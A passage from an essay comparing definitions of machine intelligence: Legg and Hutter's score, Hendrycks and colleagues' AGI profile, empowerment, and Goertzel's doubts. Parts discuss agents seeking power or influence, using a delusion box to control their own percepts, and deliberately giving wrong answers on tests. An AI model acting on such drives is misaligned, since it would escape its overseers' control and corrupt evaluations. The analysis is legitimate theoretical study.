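Legg and Hutter's score, however, is a weighted sum over all environments, while Ng's formula takes the largest difference. Suppose every environment supplies a judge and the given example is AIXI. Some environment gives the full reward for AIXI's first action and none for any other first action. An agent that starts with a different action therefore has a gap of 1, even if it performs as well as AIXI in almost every other environment.

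One can recover the full score by using a single judge that marks each policy by Υ(π):

Δ = Υ(AIXI) − Υ(π)

This ranks agents exactly as Legg and Hutter do, but the judge still contains the reward and the weights of the environments. The same method turns any score from 0 to 1 that has a top scorer into a special case, so the match reveals little about intelligence. Ng's system also receives examples of what it should produce, whereas Legg and Hutter's agent has to discover good behaviour for itself.

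### A profile of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that at least equals "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They measure this using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed by studying which test results tend to correlate. The definition covers ten domains, each worth 10% of the score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

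| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain what a positive externality is | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Update a short list of numbers | 2% | 4% |
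| Long-term memory storage | Recall what someone said yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy a text quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Newer models have long overtaken GPT-4 and GPT-5, but Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only those two in August 2026. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses the original scores.

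The profile handles Block's conversation machine better than Υ does. The machine's table of hour-long conversations could answer many of the written questions, but it has no entry for a question about what someone said the day before, so the machine would score nothing for long-term storage. It would fail there only because its table is short, and a table that covered a week of conversations would pass.

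A system that deliberately gives wrong answers still gets a low score, as it does under Υ. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the definition for fixing its domains in advance, which prevents developers from passing by selecting favourable ones, but notes that the definition does not state whether performance in response to prompts is enough.

Most criticism concerns the total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system with 90% of the marks for speed and none for long-term storage. It earns nine points towards AGI for speed, although it cannot retain anything new. Multiplying the ten domain scores and taking the tenth root would avoid this, but GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both score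 0.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total score of 90% could still have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They also warn that developers can hide a lack of memory by giving the model long records of earlier work.

### The price of a human standard

The human standard makes the definition concrete, but it also caps scores at the human level. GPT-5 already has the full 10% for mathematics. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) recounts that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The internal model that produced it would still get at most 10% for mathematics. Υ has no cap at the human level, so Genewein and colleagues could use it to place superintelligence above AGI.

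The standard is also uninformative about agents unlike people. A dog and MC-AIXI would both score close to zero, although MC-AIXI learns to act well in thousands of small artificial worlds. The definition therefore fails Legg and Hutter's requirements that a measure be general and unbiased.

Even the list of human abilities involves a choice. *A minimal dynamical model* notes that a standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch. Leaving them out suits software without a body, but it means that the domains reflect what the designers regard as cognitive.

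The deeper assumption is that the same divisions of ability suit machines. Psychologists group abilities partly because people who do well on one test tend to do well on certain others. Chen observes that nobody knows whether these correlations would hold for non-human intelligence. A good vocabulary may be evidence of quick learning in people, but a language model may have learned its vocabulary from more text than anyone could read.

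The profile can still be useful for its stated purpose of identifying human-level AI. According to the AGI Society's report, neither NVIDIA's Jensen Huang nor OpenAI's Greg Brockman specified a definition or test when claiming that AGI had arrived. A profile at least lets others check such a claim. But it defines one level of one kind of intelligence, whereas Legg and Hutter were trying to define intelligence in general.

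### Influence over the future

Empowerment needs neither human abilities nor a goal from outside. It measures how much an agent's actions can influence what the agent perceives later. Let z be a sequence of the next k actions and h′ the percepts that follow. Given the history h, empowerment is

max I(z; h′ | h)

where the maximum runs over all ways of choosing z at random. I is mutual information, the number of bits that the percepts reveal about the actions. If every sequence of actions has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results that the agent can tell apart.

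Measuring empowerment shows the mistake of the greenhouse machine that ruins its own computer. Suppose the machine chooses between the hose and the mister on each of three days, and can see which one ran. With a waterproof computer, it could produce eight different records, so its empowerment would be 3 bits. With the vulnerable computer, it can make no more choices after it uses the mister. It can use the mister on day one, two or three, or not at all, so there are four possible records and its empowerment is 2 bits. Once the computer is wet, only one record is possible and empowerment is 0, so a machine that protected its empowerment would use the hose.

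This calculation uses the true effects of the mister. AIXI would instead use its own model of the world, in which it goes on choosing, so it would calculate 3 bits and see no danger.

Empowerment also avoids a weakness of Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent, which might listen to a Geiger counter for ever. The clicks do not depend on the agent's actions, so they add nothing to its empowerment. However, an agent that maximises influence over its percepts has a strong reason to use the delusion box. If it can program the box to display any of a million pictures, it has about 20 bits of influence over its next percept, while a choice between two ways of watering gives it at most one. Measuring influence over the state of the world instead would remove this reason to use the box, but someone would then have to decide which differences in the world count.

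A more basic defect of empowerment as a definition of intelligence is that it describes the agent's situation rather than its skill, because the maximum is taken over everything the agent could do. A skilled gardener and an unskilled one with the same tools in the same greenhouse have equal empowerment. A tester could instead measure how well an agent reaches and keeps positions of influence, but that measure would have the faults of scoring agents by instrumental goals.

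### Do universal agents seek influence?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, connect this quantity to Self-AIXI, the version of AIXI that predicts its own later actions. They add a term to Self-AIXI's objective that pulls ζ, the agent's prediction of its own behaviour, towards the optimal policy π*. In simplified form, their main equation is

variational empowerment = empowerment − D(π* ‖ ζ)

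D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two policies, summed over the next k steps. Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment that never exceeds the true value. As the agent learns, D shrinks to zero and the estimate reaches its maximum. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that a universal agent maximises empowerment. They argue that such an agent may seek power out of curiosity and a drive to keep its options open, not only as a means to reward.

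The equation supports a weaker claim. If the true empowerment stays at 2 bits while D falls from 0.5 to 0, the estimate rises from 1.5 to 2 bits because learning has made it more accurate, but the agent has no more influence than before. Maximising reward can also leave an agent with no empowerment. Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 a day in a sealed room where its actions have no effect, and 0.5 a day anywhere else. Its optimal policy is to enter the room and stay, which leaves it with an empowerment of 0. Hayashi and Takahashi's claim that maximising reward often requires control is better supported, since many environments reward control.

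"Self-Predictive Universal AI" states that Self-AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score because its performance converges to AIXI's. But the score counts rewards from the first cycle, and with steep discounting, almost all of the discounted total may come before the agent converges.

### Minds that neither predict nor seek reward

Goertzel (2012), in *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?*, questions whether prediction and reward, the two ideas on which AIXI rests, apply to minds far beyond ours. He accepts that they describe people and animals fairly well, and he had used them in his own definitions. But prediction assumes that time flows from past to future, and a superintelligence might not experience time that way. Seeking reward might be a habit of young minds that live with material scarcity. He mentions the ocean in Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris*, which seems intelligent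 but is hard to picture as a reward maximiser.

Goertzel also quotes Matt Mahoney, who said that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power. Mahoney thought that none of them, except perhaps evolution, could be modelled as a reinforcement learner. Goertzel calls all these thoughts speculative, but considers the link between AIXI and real intelligence equally speculative.

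The doubt about prediction applies only if predicting means forecasting the future. Solomonoff's method predicts the next symbol in a sequence, and the symbols need not be ordered in time. A mind that perceived a whole history at once could still fill in a gap in a damaged record, and a tester could count its errors.

The doubt about reward is stronger, since a capable mind need not want reward, as the reward-avoider shows. But a definition can drop reward and still include a notion of success. Chen's definition counts benefits, Ng's measures how convincing the imitations are, and Hendrycks and colleagues' counts correct answers. Without some notion of success, it is hard to explain why Lem's ocean would be more intelligent than a pond.

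Ranking agents by a neutral measure, such as the complexity of their behaviour, would place an agent that acted at random above Deep Blue, because a long record of coin tosses almost always needs a longer description than the moves of a chess program. Mahoney's quantities have a similar problem. A library contains more knowledge than any of its readers, and a computer has the same computing power whether it runs a useful program or an empty loop.

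Carnap distinguished concepts that sort things into classes, concepts that compare them and concepts that assign them numbers. Goertzel's doubts are compatible with a concept that only sorts things into classes, under which people might recognise the ocean as a mind. To call it a greater mind than another, they would need a standard by which it does better. Goertzel does not propose one, and suggests that people may not yet have the right concepts.
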